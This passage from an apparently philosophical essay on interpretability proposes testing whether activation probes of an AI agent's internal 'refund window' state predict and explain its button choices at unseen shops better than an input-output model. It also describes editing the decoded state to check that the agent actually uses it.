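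At each new shop, the researchers would use three methods, all based on the same runs at the first shop, to predict which button the agent was about to press.

| Predictor | What it uses | What its success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Input–output model | The transcript | We can predict the choice without mentioning internal states |
| Button probe | Activations, classified by the coming click | An internal state directs the click |
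| Window probe | Activations, classified as "open" or "closed", plus the customer's preference | An internal state describes the window |

The advantage of the window probe over a rival is the average of

log₂ [p_window(a) / p_rival(a)]

where a is the button the agent actually pressed, and each p is the probability that a predictor gave to it. If the window probe always gave the actual button a probability of 0.8 and the rival always gave it 0.5, the advantage would be about 0.68 bits per choice. The content attribution earns its place if the window probe beats both rivals, especially on the agent's mistakes.

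The comparison is useful only if the input–output model is fairly simple. An exact copy of the agent would also be an input–output model, and it would predict the agent's choices as well as anything could, without explaining them. But if the model were too weak, the probe would outperform it too easily. A reasonable compromise is to give the model about as many adjustable parameters as the probe, along with a good summary of the text produced by a separate language model.

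The edit tests whether the agent uses what the probe finds. At a new shop, switching the pattern should change the choice only for customers who prefer refunds. It should also stop the agent from requesting a refund too late because the pattern is wrongly "open". Millière and Buckner propose the same kind of check for a model that chooses a plural verb after a singular subject.

The researchers can compare the predictors on any shops they didn't use to train them. To rule out look-up as well, they need shops unlike anything in the agent's own training, so it would be safest to invent them.

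A positive result would mean the researchers had used what the pattern is supposedly about to predict how it behaves at shops they hadn't studied. Gallagher could still call the pattern a variable in a dynamical system, but it would be hard to maintain that the content only stands in for an explanation. A negative result would be less decisive, because the probe might have learned something peculiar to the first shop.

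None of the agent experiments described in earlier sections took a decoded description of the agent's situation from one environment and edited it to predict choices in another, though other groups may have done so. Some ran part of this test, either by trying a probe on new material or by changing activations.
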